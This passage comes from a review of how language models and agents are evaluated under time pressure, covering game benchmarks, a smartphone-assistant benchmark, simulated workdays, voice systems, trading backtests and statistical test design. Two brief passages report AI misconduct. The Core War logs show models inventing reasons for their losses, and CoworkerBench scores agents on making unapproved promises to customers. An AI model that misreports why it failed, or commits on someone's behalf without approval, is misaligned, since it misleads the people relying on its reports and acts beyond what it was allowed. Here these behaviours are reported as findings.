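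Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of rounds overall but less than a third of those that followed a loss, and Yang and colleagues conclude that models have trouble reconsidering a failed strategy. Part of the drop occurs because a model that has just lost is more likely to be facing a strong opponent. For example, a model that won 95% of rounds against half of its opponents and 47% against the other half would win 71% overall but only 51% after a loss, even if it always played the same way. Sonnet 4.5's actual drop was larger than the one in this example.

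In the logs, models also invented reasons for their losses and changed code without checking that the change helped. Seeing the opponent's code made little difference. When it was available in Core War, Sonnet 4.5 looked at it in 99% of rounds and won slightly fewer than before, while GPT-5 looked in only 13% and won 7.8 percentage points more. Sonnet 4.5 won no rounds against an expert's bot. These were the leading models of 2025, and more recent ones may do better, but the StarSkirmish results show a similar gap.

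### Instructions for a faster model

Some games are hard to reduce to a program, and a decision model such as Jev can't write one. Pan and colleagues instead had a slow model write instructions for a fast one, in a method called TORSI (Two-Timescale Offline Recursive Self-Improvement). The teacher was GPT-6.1-sol, the better player when the games were paused. Each round has five steps:

1. Jev plays ten feedback tasks in each game with the clock running, and the harness records what it saw, what it chose, when each action took effect and what happened.
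2. The teacher studies the failures. It then returns to saved positions and tries other actions with the game paused or slowed down, because a recording can't show what a different move would have done.
3. Jev tries draft instructions at its normal speed, and the teacher revises them.
4. The teacher writes short general rules based on what Jev can observe. In Mario, one rule is to release the jump button before jumping again. In Snake, another is to keep an escape route instead of chasing food into a dead end.
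5. Jev plays ten separate validation tasks. The new instructions replace the old ones only if they achieve a strictly higher average score in that game.

The next round starts from whichever instructions won. The final test scores come from ten more tasks in each game, which are not used to choose the instructions.

| Game | Validation, at start | Validation, round 1 | Validation, round 2 | Test, at start | Test, adopted |
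|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 31.2 | 32.5 | 22.4 | 21.8 | 25.0 |
| Snake | 16.6 | 17.7 | 27.2 | 15.0 | 26.6 |
| Tetris | 16.5 | 23.7 | 25.0 | 17.7 | 27.8 |
| Temple | 3.7 | 47.0 | 26.3 | 10.9 | 24.9 |
| River | 20.4 | 24.6 | 27.7 | 8.6 | 24.9 |
| Bird | 10.0 | 18.0 | 19.2 | 7.1 | 16.0 |

Jev's average test score rose from 13.51 to 24.19, with gains in all six games. The validation step rejected the second-round instructions for Mario and Temple, which would also have lowered the test scores in those games. The whole process cost $24.39, about as much as having GPT-6.1-sol play 48 tasks itself.

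The improvement depended on practice. When the teacher wrote instructions from the recorded failures alone, without practice, the average after one round was 13.08, slightly worse than with the original instructions. Practice by the teacher alone gave 14.14 and practice by Jev alone gave 13.07, but the two together gave 19.35. The version with both may have benefited from more practice overall, since Pan and colleagues did not keep the amount of practice equal across versions.

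In the same experiment, all three reduced versions produced Snake instructions that cut Jev's validation score by about half or more, and the validation step rejected them. But validation uses only ten tasks per game, so it can accept harmful instructions. For Temple, instructions written without practice raised the validation score by less than one point, so Jev adopted them, and its test score fell from 10.9 to 4.2.

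Pan and colleagues also gave Jev's final instructions, unchanged, to three other models. StartLux 4B's average doubled from 12.22 to 25.05, but four fifths of that gain came from Temple, where its score rose from 2.0 to 64.5. Over the other five games, its average rose only from about 14 to 17. StartLux 27B improved from 16.62 to 20.43 but got worse at Tetris and Temple. MiMo, a slower language model, rose only from 5.95 to 7.30. The instructions evidently can help models other than Jev, although all these tests used the games the teacher had written the instructions for. The method also needs saved positions that the teacher can replay, which many real situations don't offer.

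Jev's final score is still about 76 points short of the reference target of 100, but time pressure doesn't explain most of that gap. Its teacher, GPT-6.1-sol, averaged only 43.9 with the games paused and no limit on thinking time, which is already about 56 points short. The other 20 points reflect some mixture of Jev's delay, knowledge the teacher couldn't put into short rules, and rules Jev couldn't follow.

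The instructions may have improved Jev's decisions without helping it cope with delay. In Bird, it scored 16.0 with instructions and with the game running, more than twice the 6.9 it scored without instructions and with the game paused, so the instructions must have improved its decisions in that game. Testing Jev with instructions and with the games paused would separate the two effects. If its paused score rose as much as its running score, the instructions would have made it a better player but no less sensitive to time.

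## Assistants, voice systems and trading agents on a live clock

Games are convenient for testing speed, but people mostly use language models for other work, such as sending messages, answering callers or managing investments. Delay can cause problems there too, although the deadlines are often much longer than a tick of Snake. In conversation, a reply can also come too early.

### A phone that keeps running

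*GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants on a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, including email, chat, a calendar and a taxi service. The benchmark has 800 tasks written by people, in five groups of 160. Execution tasks require a long series of changes, such as updating many contacts, and Search tasks require finding information across apps. The other three groups test handling ambiguous requests, adapting to changes of plan, and acting at the right time. Another 320 tasks repeat some of these with random errors, or with other agents in place of the apps.

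*ARE* (2025) describes the platform that runs the phone. It schedules events, such as a friend's reply one minute after the model writes, that arrive whether or not the model is ready. The researchers freeze the simulation while the model generates a reply, then move it forward by the generation time, so that outages and rate limits don't distort the timing. Lin and colleagues did much the same in their 3D games.

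The clock stops between turns, after the agent has reported back to the user. It jumps ahead when the agent uses a tool to wait, so a three-minute wait takes almost no real time. *SCLATE* (2026) reran 25 of the Time tasks on a similar platform and found jumps in about half the runs, which shortened them by a factor of up to 4.3.

Each Time task fits within five minutes. The agent must act either at a set time, such as following up in two minutes if someone hasn't replied, or when something happens, such as buying a pair of shoes as soon as the right size is in stock. In one task, the agent asks the user's colleagues who will order a cab, waits three minutes, and orders one itself if nobody answers.

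The task writers also recorded the correct actions. A program matches the agent's actions to these, and a language model judges free text such as the wording of an email. For a timed action, the program also measures the delay since the step it depends on, and accepts anything from 5 seconds early to 25 seconds late. The cab order must therefore come between 2 minutes 55 seconds and 3 minutes 25 seconds after the messages. An "immediate" reaction has a nominal delay of 2 seconds, so the agent has 27 seconds to act. That is about 40 ticks of Pan and colleagues' Snake, but an agent that needs three model calls to read a notification, check a price and place an order will miss the deadline if each call takes 10 seconds.

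These are some of the scores, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Overall | Execution | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 42.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 (low effort) | 34.6% | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5 (minimal effort) | 18.2% | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 34.8% | 57.9% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 39.2% | 7.3% |
| GPT-4o | 7.4% | 8.3% | 5.8% |

GPT-5 at high effort had the best overall score but failed every Time task in all three runs. The first three rows differ only in reasoning effort. As effort rises, the Execution score goes up and the Time score goes down. GPT-4o, which completed only 8.3% of the Execution tasks, beat all three versions of GPT-5 on Time.

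Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* has 16 entries, including these six. The Spearman correlation between Execution and Time, calculated from the leaderboard's scores, is 0.38, or 0.63 without GPT-5 at high effort. Most scores on Time are below 3%, so their order is partly due to chance.

Froger and colleagues also ran the Time tasks in an "instant" mode, which doesn't count the model's computing time. GPT-5 at high effort rose from zero to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Changing the clock reversed the two models' ranking, as it did for the two models Pan and colleagues tested in games. The tasks and checks stayed the same, so GPT-5's zero was a result of its slowness. But even in instant mode, it failed about two thirds of the tasks. Some of the tasks require several actions at nearly the same moment, which a harness that makes one call at a time can't do.

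### Newer scores

GPT-5 is an old model by now, but there are few newer Time scores. As of June 2026, the leaderboard had no entry later than September 2025. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, tested three newer models on 32 Time tasks. As single agents, DeepSeek-V3.2 passed 21.9%, Gemini 3 Flash 25.0% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 28.1%. The best result was 37.5%, from a system in which one model directs several others and can change their instructions while they work.

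All four scores are far above Claude 4 Sonnet's 8.1%, but that comparison is fair only if the harness counted computing time. If it didn't, they should be compared with the instant-mode scores of 26.7% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 34.4% for GPT-5. The three single agents are only one or two tasks apart.

The choice of harness and tasks can matter more than the model. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 33.6% over the four task groups that Feng and colleagues used. In *A Two-Tier Perspective on Inference-Time Parallelism in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the same model solved only about 7% of Gaia2-mini, a 160-task selection from the benchmark, with one attempt per task.

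Stronger models have recent scores on the untimed tasks. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.4 solved 70.9% of a selection of Execution tasks and DeepSeek v4 Pro solved 70.1%, but they tested the models only on the Execution and Search groups. Both models could be much better or much worse than GPT-5 at the Time tasks, and their Execution scores don't show which.

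### A workday with a fixed price per turn

An assistant can also miss a deadline through poor planning. In *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), this is the only way to miss one. The agent spends a simulated workday in one of 60 occupations, such as programming director at a television station, and other language models play its colleagues. Each turn advances the simulated clock by 30 seconds, however many tokens the agent writes and however slow its server is.

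More reasoning helped on this clock. It cut failures to take a required action by 30%, and failures to hold back, such as making an unapproved promise to a customer, by 10%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, solving 68.2% of tasks in a single run but only 50.0% in all three of its runs. The tasks differ from Gaia2's, but the opposite effects of reasoning are what we would expect when only Gaia2's clock counts thinking time.

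General benchmark scores also predicted how well models did most of this work. The Epoch Capabilities Index had a correlation of 0.87 with the share of checks a model passed, excluding checks on keeping information confidential, and only 0.30 with the share of confidentiality checks passed. A general index can therefore predict performance well in an interactive setting with deadlines, at least when slow thinking is not penalized, but it can still be a poor predictor of a particular skill.

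Barres and colleagues had 54 professionals do some of the same workdays. On eight of the tasks, people working alone met 39.6% of the checks, and GPT-6.2 Astra met 79.1%. But the people's clock ran at eight times normal speed, to fit a working day into an hour. A person who spent a minute reading an email used up eight simulated minutes, as much as a model used in 16 turns. The gap therefore reflects the people's reading speed as well as their judgment, while the model's speed did not affect its score.

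### When to speak and when to wait

Static tests of voice systems supply a complete recorded turn or a fixed conversation history and grade the reply, so the system never has to work out whether the speaker has finished. In a live test, the harness streams the user's audio in real time, including pauses and interruptions, and records the system's voice on the same timeline. The recording can then show that the system gave the right answer too early, while the user was still asking the question.

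*InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test on seven systems. Six are *full-duplex*, meaning they listen while they speak. Three of these are commercial services (OpenAI's GPT-Live and GPT-Realtime, and Google's Gemini Live), and three are open models that the researchers ran themselves (Moshi, PersonaPlex and Freeze-Omni). The seventh is a *cascade*, in which one program transcribes the user's turn, GPT-4o-mini writes an answer, and another program reads it aloud.

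The timing items test whether a system:

- waits through a 1.5-second pause in the middle of a sentence
- starts to answer a question no more than 2.5 seconds after it ends
- makes a short sound of acknowledgment during a long story
- keeps talking when the user just says "ok" or "mhm"
- deals with the new request when the user interrupts

The spoken tasks mostly test whether the system gives the right answer, for example to a logic puzzle, but some also depend on timing. In one type, the system must stay silent while the user thinks aloud, then answer when asked. The memory test has ten conversations of more than twenty turns, with 52 questions about what the user has said. Some ask about things the user never mentioned, such as which shop to go to, and the system should point this out. Separate items cover whispering and volume.

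| System | Spoken tasks | Timing | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 76% | 49% | 75% |
| Gemini Live | 72% | 77% | 88% |
| GPT-Realtime | 70% | 70% | 67% |
| GPT-Live | 68% | 86% | 85% |
| PersonaPlex | 18% | 68% | 30% |
| Freeze-Omni | 8% | 57% | 35% |
| Moshi | 6% | 41% | 14% |

The cascade scored best at answering but second worst at timing. Among the six full-duplex systems, spoken-task and timing scores have a Spearman correlation of 0.83, mainly because of the gap between the commercial services and the open models. Adding the cascade lowers the correlation to 0.36. The three commercial services passed 34, 35 and 36 of the 50 spoken tasks, scores too close to rank them.

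The cascade's lead in spoken tasks also comes partly from the test's design. In these tasks it receives each user turn whole, so it can't speak while the user thinks aloud, and it automatically passes all ten items that test for this. On the other 40 items, Gemini Live passed 29, the cascade 28, and the two OpenAI services 27 each.

The cascade's poor timing is weak evidence about its language model. The cascade treats half a second of silence as the end of a turn, so it interrupted during every 1.5-second pause. If it waited 1.6 seconds, it would not interrupt during those pauses. With the 0.7 seconds the researchers allow for processing, it would then start answering after 2.3 seconds, still within the limit. A caller might find that slow, since people typically start speaking slightly before the other person has finished.

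### A delay that improves the score

In conversation, a slow connection can hide a system's mistakes. He et al. timed every system from where the user would hear it, so GPT-Live's times included about 1.5 seconds of network delay. When they used the server's own clock to remove that delay, GPT-Live's timing score fell from 86% to 56%, about the same as Freeze-Omni's.

GPT-Live waited through 23 of 30 pauses as the user heard it, but by its server's clock it started speaking during 28 of the 30. If a reply starts at the beginning of a 1.5-second pause and takes 1.5 seconds to arrive, the user hears it only when the pause is over. GPT-Live also began many of its answers before the question ended, but because of the delay, the user heard most of them afterward. A faster connection would therefore make it interrupt more. The other two commercial services don't report server times, so delays may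 be hiding early replies in their scores too.

Faster replies would help with other items. In one, the system must correct a grammar mistake between 50 and 300 milliseconds after the wrong word, while the user is still talking. Every system failed on every attempt, and none would have passed even with a one-second limit.

He and colleagues compared the systems' live scores, which already include the loss from having to listen and speak in real time. They didn't also give the systems the same conversations as static tests, so their results don't show how large that loss is for each system.

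### Past prices and live markets

A *backtest* replays past market prices, lets an agent buy and sell, and calculates what the agent would have earned. It normally runs on a paused clock, so prices don't change while the agent decides what to do. In live trading, prices keep moving, and an order goes through at whatever price is available when it arrives.

Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, reviewed 80 systems that make trades and measure the results in backtests, simulations, benchmarks or live markets. Many of the studies don't report basic precautions:

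- Fifty report keeping the test period separate from the earlier data used to develop the system. Without this, an agent may "predict" events it already knows about, and a language model may also remember them from its training.
- Forty-seven include the cost of trading. An agent that replaces its whole portfolio every trading day and pays 0.1% each time would lose about 22% of its money in a year.
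- Forty-eight deal with survivorship. A list of today's large companies leaves out those that failed, which makes almost any strategy look better.
- Forty-seven state how orders go through, for example whether an agent that has seen the closing price can still buy at it.

If a backtest fills every order at the price the agent saw, a model that takes a minute to decide earns exactly as much on the same trades as one that takes a second. Live trading removes this problem and includes real trading costs. But profit from a live trial is weak evidence of how fast an agent can make good decisions, mainly because luck affects profit so much.

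Suppose an agent beats the market by an average of 10% a year, an excellent record, with a standard deviation of 20% a year in its lead. After one month, it would still be behind the market about 44% of the time. Its average lead would take 16 years to reach two standard deviations. If six agents with no skill traded independently for a month with the same variation, the best of them would finish about 7% ahead of the market on average. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so newer models would replace the ones being tested long before a trial could rule out luck.

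The direction of the market can also determine the result. When prices rise, an agent that buys on the first day and then does nothing makes a profit, and a slow agent may look good because it rarely trades. Subtracting the market's return removes only part of this effect if some agents take larger risks than others.

For many strategies, a delay of a few seconds hardly matters. If a share moves at random and typically moves 1.3% over a trading day of six and a half hours, it typically moves about 0.05% in 30 seconds, as often in the agent's favour as against it. An agent that trades once a day can therefore think for 30 seconds at almost no cost. Delay becomes expensive when others are reacting to the same news, because the price then tends to move before the slow agent's order arrives. The HFTBench simulation is designed to reward fast agents, whereas a live trial of a daily strategy could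 find no penalty for slowness simply because the strategy doesn't need speed.

### What testers gain and lose

Live settings include delays that a simulation may leave out. GPT-Live's 1.5-second delay came from the researchers' own connection, and neither a paused clock nor a token clock would have counted it. The wall clock that Tang and colleagues used for their web tasks counts such delays too, but on imitation websites. Real users also respond to bad timing. A caller who hears nothing may repeat the question or hang up, whereas the recorded user in InteractionBench says the same words to every system.

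Live testing reduces experimental control, even in fairly controlled setups. A test by He and colleagues was meant to interrupt some systems three seconds into their replies. For three of the systems, the audio arrived faster than it played, so the interruption came after less than a second. The interruption scores of the seven systems are therefore not directly comparable.

The people an agent works with are another source of variation. Barres et al. reran 30 of their workdays with a different language model playing the colleagues. With DeepSeek 4.1 as the agent, success rates on individual tasks correlated at only 0.47 with those from the original colleagues, compared with 0.84 between two sets of runs with the same colleagues. Barres et al. can at least repeat a workday from the same starting point and discard a run if a scripted event goes wrong. A company that tests an assistant on its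 customers can't do either, and nobody can replay a live market to see how much a trading agent would have earned on a faster server.

Without repetition, it is also harder to tell why an agent failed. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer screen, points out that a success rate doesn't show whether the agent missed a change, relied on an outdated view, or acted too late. Its test environment separately records when the environment changes, when the agent can see the change, when it commits to a decision, and when its action arrives. A trading firm can log the last three, but it often can't determine when the news behind a price change first reached the market.

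## How to design a timed interactive evaluation

When an agent fails in a live setting, testers often can't tell whether it was slow, careless or unlucky. They can separate these explanations by designing their own test, but they have to make several choices before the first run. If they get any of these choices wrong, the test still produces a score that looks normal.

### State the claim

"Model A is good under time pressure" is too vague to test. Two testable claims are "On our booking site this month, model A completes more requests within a minute than model B" and "Model A decides better than model B when every token of thinking takes the same time". Testing the first requires measuring real elapsed time, while testing the second requires counting each token as a fixed amount of time. The two tests could rank the same models in opposite orders.

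*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises testers to define what they are measuring, say what the definition leaves out, and measure each component separately. In a timed test, the components include how good the model's decisions are, how quickly it makes them, and how well it reads the screen and works the controls. The guide is mainly about automatically graded questions, but many of its practices also suit tests of agents.

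According to the guide, the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a difference in scores comes from whatever the testers varied, and external validity means that the result would hold in real use. Designers of timed tests often have to sacrifice some of one kind of validity to get more of the other.

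### Choose tasks that delay can spoil

Designers can check whether a task depends on speed before they pay to run any model. They can write a simple bot that does the task well, delay its actions by half a second, one second and five seconds, and see whether its score falls. If the score doesn't fall with a five-second delay, the task won't penalise a model for taking five seconds instead of one. *ROAR* used the same kind of delay check with a language model instead of a bot.

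The tasks also need the right difficulty. If a model scores near zero with the clock paused, a small loss when the clock runs doesn't mean that it handles time pressure well. A task that is manageable with the clock paused can also become hopeless when it runs, as the hard level of StarCraft II did in Park and colleagues' check. If very different models get the same low score, as five of Pan and colleagues' models did in Snake, the task may be too hard. Easier levels, slower clocks and credit for partial progress all help, although with partial credit a high score no longer means that the model finished the task.

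If testers keep only the tasks that a model solved with the clock paused, time pressure can appear to lower its score even when it has no effect. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving each of 50 tasks, whether the clock is paused or running. It solves about 25 with the clock paused. If testers keep only those, its score is 100% with the clock paused and about 50% with it running. Testers can avoid this by using pilot runs to choose the tasks, then running the chosen tasks again under both conditions and scoring only the new runs.

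For similar reasons, evaluators should not adjust prompts or the harness on the tasks that produce the final scores. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests exploring with two to five items, using most of the rest for tuning, and keeping 20% to 30% for the final evaluation. Tang and colleagues keep 30 of their 50 tasks private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

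### Run every task on both clocks

Each model should do each task with the clock paused and with it running, using the same boards, legal actions and reasoning effort. Without the paused score, a low score with the clock running could be due to slowness or poor play.

Adding a clock normally changes the prompt too, because the prompt has to tell the model how time works. A third condition, in which the game waits for the model but the prompt describes a running clock, can separate the effects of the two changes. If the model does worse in this condition than in the untimed one, the wording causes part of the loss.

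A paused game also needs a rule for how far time moves after each action, which determines how many decisions the model gets. If time advances by one second, a five-minute game allows 300 decisions, but a model that takes five seconds per reply makes only 60 when the game runs without pauses. Testers could add a paused run in which time advances by five seconds after each action. The model then also makes 60 decisions, but each is based on the current screen. Testers can compare its score in this run with its unpaused score to measure the effect of acting on old information, and with its score in the one-second paused run to measure the effect of acting less often.

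Pausing the clock while a slow model responds can make runs expensive, because the model makes more decisions. If it makes 300 decisions instead of 60, it needs five times as many model calls. Testers who base their budget only on runs with the clock running may run out of money halfway through the comparison.

### Wall clock or token clock

To support claims about a product, evaluators should time it with a wall clock and use the same provider, region and settings as its users. For claims about the model itself, they should measure time in tokens, so that server speed doesn't affect the result.

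A wall-clock test can make a model look poor when its server is busy. In Pan and colleagues' Tetris games, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash had a median reply time of 2.6 seconds, and 95% of its replies took less than about 3.8 seconds. In Snake, its median was 3.3 seconds, but 5% of its replies took 36.8 seconds or longer. Its thinking mode was off in both games, so the long waits probably came from the service. Testers can spot such delays by logging the number of tokens with every reply time, because a long wait for a short reply suggests a server problem. They can also alternate between models within the same hour and repeat the runs at different times of day, so that a busy period affects all the models.

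Providers sometimes serve an altered copy of a model, for example one with fewer bits per number or a shorter prompt limit. The International Network recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores. Running a short static benchmark through the same provider before a timed test is a convenient way to do this.

The main risk with a token clock is the choice of rate. In the Gomoku game described earlier, Gemini 3.8 Flash generated 1,501 tokens in 12.52 seconds, or about 120 a second, and had ten seconds to move. The table shows how long different clocks would count for that reply and for an invented one of 700 tokens:

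| Clock | 1,501 tokens | 700 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens a second | 46.9 s | 21.9 s |
| 64 tokens a second | 23.5 s | 10.9 s |
| 128 tokens a second | 11.7 s | 5.5 s |
| The real server's average | 12.5 s | 5.8 s |

The longer reply misses the deadline in every row, so the finding that the model thought for too long doesn't depend on the rate. The shorter reply would arrive four seconds early on the real server, but a clock set to 64 tokens a second would make it late and penalise the model for a delay that its users would never see. If a model's servers generate only 40 tokens a second, a clock set to 128 would hide delays that its users would see.

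Testers should therefore report scores at several rates, alongside each model's measured rate, and say which conclusions hold at all of them. In Tang and colleagues' low-effort runs, Gemini 3.8 Flash came first at 32 and 64 tokens a second and tied for first at 128, so its lead over the other five models is fairly safe. Kimi K3's rank depends on the rate, so any statement of its rank has to include the rate. Each rate needs a new set of runs, because a different delay changes the screens a model sees and the choices it makes from then on.

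The testers must also say which tokens they count. Tang and colleagues count reasoning tokens as well as those in the visible reply, using the provider's figures. For Google's Gemini Live models, they leave out the tokens for generated speech because the models act through commands.

### Ticks, default actions and observations

The task should determine the speed of the world. A test of a booking assistant can copy how quickly seats sell on a real site. A game has no such reference, so using several speeds is safer. If every model takes much longer than a tick, the scores mostly reflect the default action, and if every model is much faster, the time pressure doesn't affect the scores.

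The observation rate, or how often the model sees the world, is a separate setting. Tang and colleagues' web pages update 60 times per simulated second, but the model gets at most one screenshot per second. An enemy that turns between two screenshots can catch even a model that replies instantly. If a failure also occurs on the paused clock but disappears with more frequent screenshots, the observation rate caused it. However, extra screenshots make the prompt longer, which can slow the replies.

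The default action should match what would happen in real use if the agent did nothing. For example, a car keeps rolling, while a half-completed form stays as it is. Testers can run an agent that never acts and use its score as the baseline. A slow model that only matches this baseline has contributed nothing. If the inactive agent beats models that play well when the clock is paused, the task rewards inaction. Running such an agent on LastStand, the game with the falling tiles, would have revealed this problem before any model played.

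A harness can handle much of what the test is supposed to measure. In Pan and colleagues' Tetris, the harness lists the possible placements of each piece and describes the resulting shape of the board. When the model replies, the harness checks whether the piece can still reach the chosen placement and, if it can't, can query the model again. In River, it converts the model's choice into continuous steering. This help lets models that can't read images take part, but the score then reflects both the model and the harness. A baseline that chooses at random from the same options shows how much the harness achieves alone.

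The harness also affects speed. Tang and colleagues remove old screenshots ten at a time instead of one by one, so the beginning of the prompt stays the same for many turns and the server can reuse its earlier computation. A harness that changed the beginning of the prompt at every step could slow every reply, and the delay would look like slowness in the model.

### Baselines and opponents

A random policy and a simple rule-based bot take almost no compute to run, and they provide baselines for interpreting the scores. At the faster setting in *ROAR*, the two smallest models averaged 0.07 over the four levels, barely above the 0.06 for random actions. Even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was no better than the random policy at avoiding fire at that speed. Turrets that locked on hit it 89% of the time, compared with 85% for the random policy.

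A human baseline costs more, and people should be tested as carefully as the models. They should have time to practise and do the tasks on both clocks. Otherwise a low score could come from short deadlines or complicated instructions, as on Tang and colleagues' web tasks.

Changing the opponents can change what a competitive score means without anyone noticing. In *ROAR*'s turn-based competitive level, Gemma-4 E4B scored 0.07 against a group that included Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.12 against a group of locally run models and simple bots. Its cooperative score, which doesn't depend on rivals, was 0.05 both times. A fixed panel of opponents, including some bots that never change, avoids this problem. Starting positions also affect scores, so *ROAR* rotated each group of four models through all four positions, with five random seeds for each, to prevent any model from keeping a favourable corner.

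### How many tasks, and how many runs

With 50 tasks and a success rate of 44%, the best single result in Tang et al.'s Realtime-Bench, the standard error is

√(0.44 · 0.56 / 50) ≈ 0.07

or 7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 14 points either way, from 30% to 58%. Narrowing it to 5 points either way would take about 380 tasks. Testers should do this calculation before they build the test, because it may show that the test can't detect the difference they care about.

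Testing a model on the same tasks with the clock paused and with it running can measure the clock's effect much more precisely than using different tasks for each condition. Suppose a model solves 30 of 50 tasks with the clock paused and 22 of 50 with it running, a difference of 16 percentage points. If the two sets of tasks were different, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be −3 to 35 points, so the clock might have no effect. If the tasks were the same, and the model solved 21 in both conditions, 19 in neither, nine only with the clock paused and one only with it running, the interval would be 4 to 28 points.

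Running the same tasks on both clocks makes the comparison more precise, because a hard task is hard on both and its difficulty cancels out. Only the ten tasks with different results matter. If the clock made no difference, each of them would be equally likely to favour either clock, and a split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur only about 2% of the time. Between two wall-clock runs of GPT-6 Astra at high effort, the results of about five of the 50 tasks changed by chance on average, but such changes should not favour one clock.

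Repeating the runs may help less than expected, depending on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, or performance on the particular questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, or performance on the wider population of similar questions. The standard errors below, in percentage points, follow from GPT-6 Astra's published results at high effort. The last row assumes the model would perform equally well and equally consistently on 100 additional tasks.

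| Design | For the tasks in the test | For similar tasks in general |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, once each | 3.1 | 7.0 |
| 50 tasks, three times each | 1.8 | 6.6 |
| 150 tasks, once each | 1.8 | 4.0 |

Running the same tasks three times greatly improves the estimate for those tasks but barely improves the estimate for tasks in general. Even unlimited repeats would leave an error of about 6.4 points, because the test contains only 50 tasks. Spending the same money on new tasks would improve the general estimate more.

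Measuring reliability still requires running each task more than once, because a single run can't show how often a model's result changes. Setting the model's randomness to zero doesn't make its replies identical, partly because the server processes each request together with others. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement. The Princeton researchers use five per task, and found that reliability improved only slightly between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily.

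### Why pass^3 can be so high

GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 at high effort was 36%, although the cube of its average success rate is only 8%. If *p* is the model's chance of solving a given task, then over *N* tasks

pass^k = (sum of *p^k* over all tasks) / *N*

Pass^k equals the average success rate raised to the power *k* only if *p* is the same for every task. Otherwise it is higher. If *p* is one or zero for every task, pass^k equals the average success rate however large *k* is.

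Astra came close to this extreme. The published figures imply that it solved 18 of the 50 tasks (the full 36%) in all three runs, solved 25 in none, and had mixed results on only seven.

At low effort, Astra's average was almost the same, 42.0% compared with 42.7%, but it solved only 15 tasks every time and had mixed results on 12. With 50 tasks, that difference could be due to chance. Still, it illustrates a point Princeton University stresses, that two systems with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. Users can avoid the tasks a system always fails, or give them to a person, but they can't do this when its failures are unpredictable.

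In static tests, NIST found that a group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent when they repeated a question, but their results varied more between questions. With equal averages, that consistency would normally give the table problems a higher pass^3, the chance of answering a question correctly on all three attempts.

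Three runs can also make a model look more reliable than it is. A model that solves a task 80% of the time has a 51% chance of solving it in all three runs, and a 33% chance of solving it in all five if the test uses five. Pass^3 is therefore not enough evidence for a user who needs the agent to succeed a hundred times in a row.

### What to report

Readers need enough detail to tell a change in the model from a change in the test, including the exact model version, the provider, the dates and times of the runs, the reasoning effort, the harness version and the prompts. For a timed test, they also need the median and 95th-percentile reply times, the action age, and the share of steps that used the default action.

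Cost belongs in the same table as the scores. In Pan and colleagues' running-clock test, a task cost about one cent with Jev and 51 cents with GPT-6.1-sol. A buyer may prefer a slightly worse model that costs much less, and a researcher can use the cost per task to work out how many repeat runs they can afford.

Testers should also decide in advance how to count runs that fail for technical reasons. When a test is timed by wall clock, server delays are part of the result, but a server crash may not be. In Tang et al.'s Realtime-Bench, OpenAI's decision model passed 14 of its 150 runs, and another 26 were invalid. Counting the invalid runs as failures gives the published success rate of 9.3%, while excluding them would give 11.3%.

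Automatic grading needs checking as well. If a language model is used as a grader, the International Network recommends comparing its judgments with human judgments on a representative sample. It also recommends reading the records of failed or strange runs, and warns that automation can lead testers to focus on whatever a program can easily score. In a timed test, for example, a program can easily record that an order went through before the deadline, but checking whether it was the order the customer wanted is harder.

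### When a static test is the better choice

A static test is enough if the claim is about knowledge or a single skill. It is also better for finding out why a model fails a task even when the clock is paused, since separate questions can test its understanding of the rules, its reading of the board and its planning. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says automated benchmarks can't serve every purpose but may be particularly useful when time, expertise or resources are short.

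Timing also matters little when opportunities last much longer than the model takes to reply. If they typically last a hundred times as long, the loss is about 1% by the formula from the break-even example, far too small for a test with 50 tasks to detect. Decision quality then matters much more than speed, so the money is better spent on additional questions.

Some tasks with deadlines can be tested without interaction. Suppose a model sorts incoming messages, each message is independent, and a label is useful only within a fixed time. The testers can run a static set of messages, record how long each answer takes, and count the answers that are both correct and on time. They can calculate the score for any deadline from the same run, although a model that knew the deadline might have thought for less time. This method stops working when one answer affects the next problem, as in Snake,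 where a late turn changes every board that follows.
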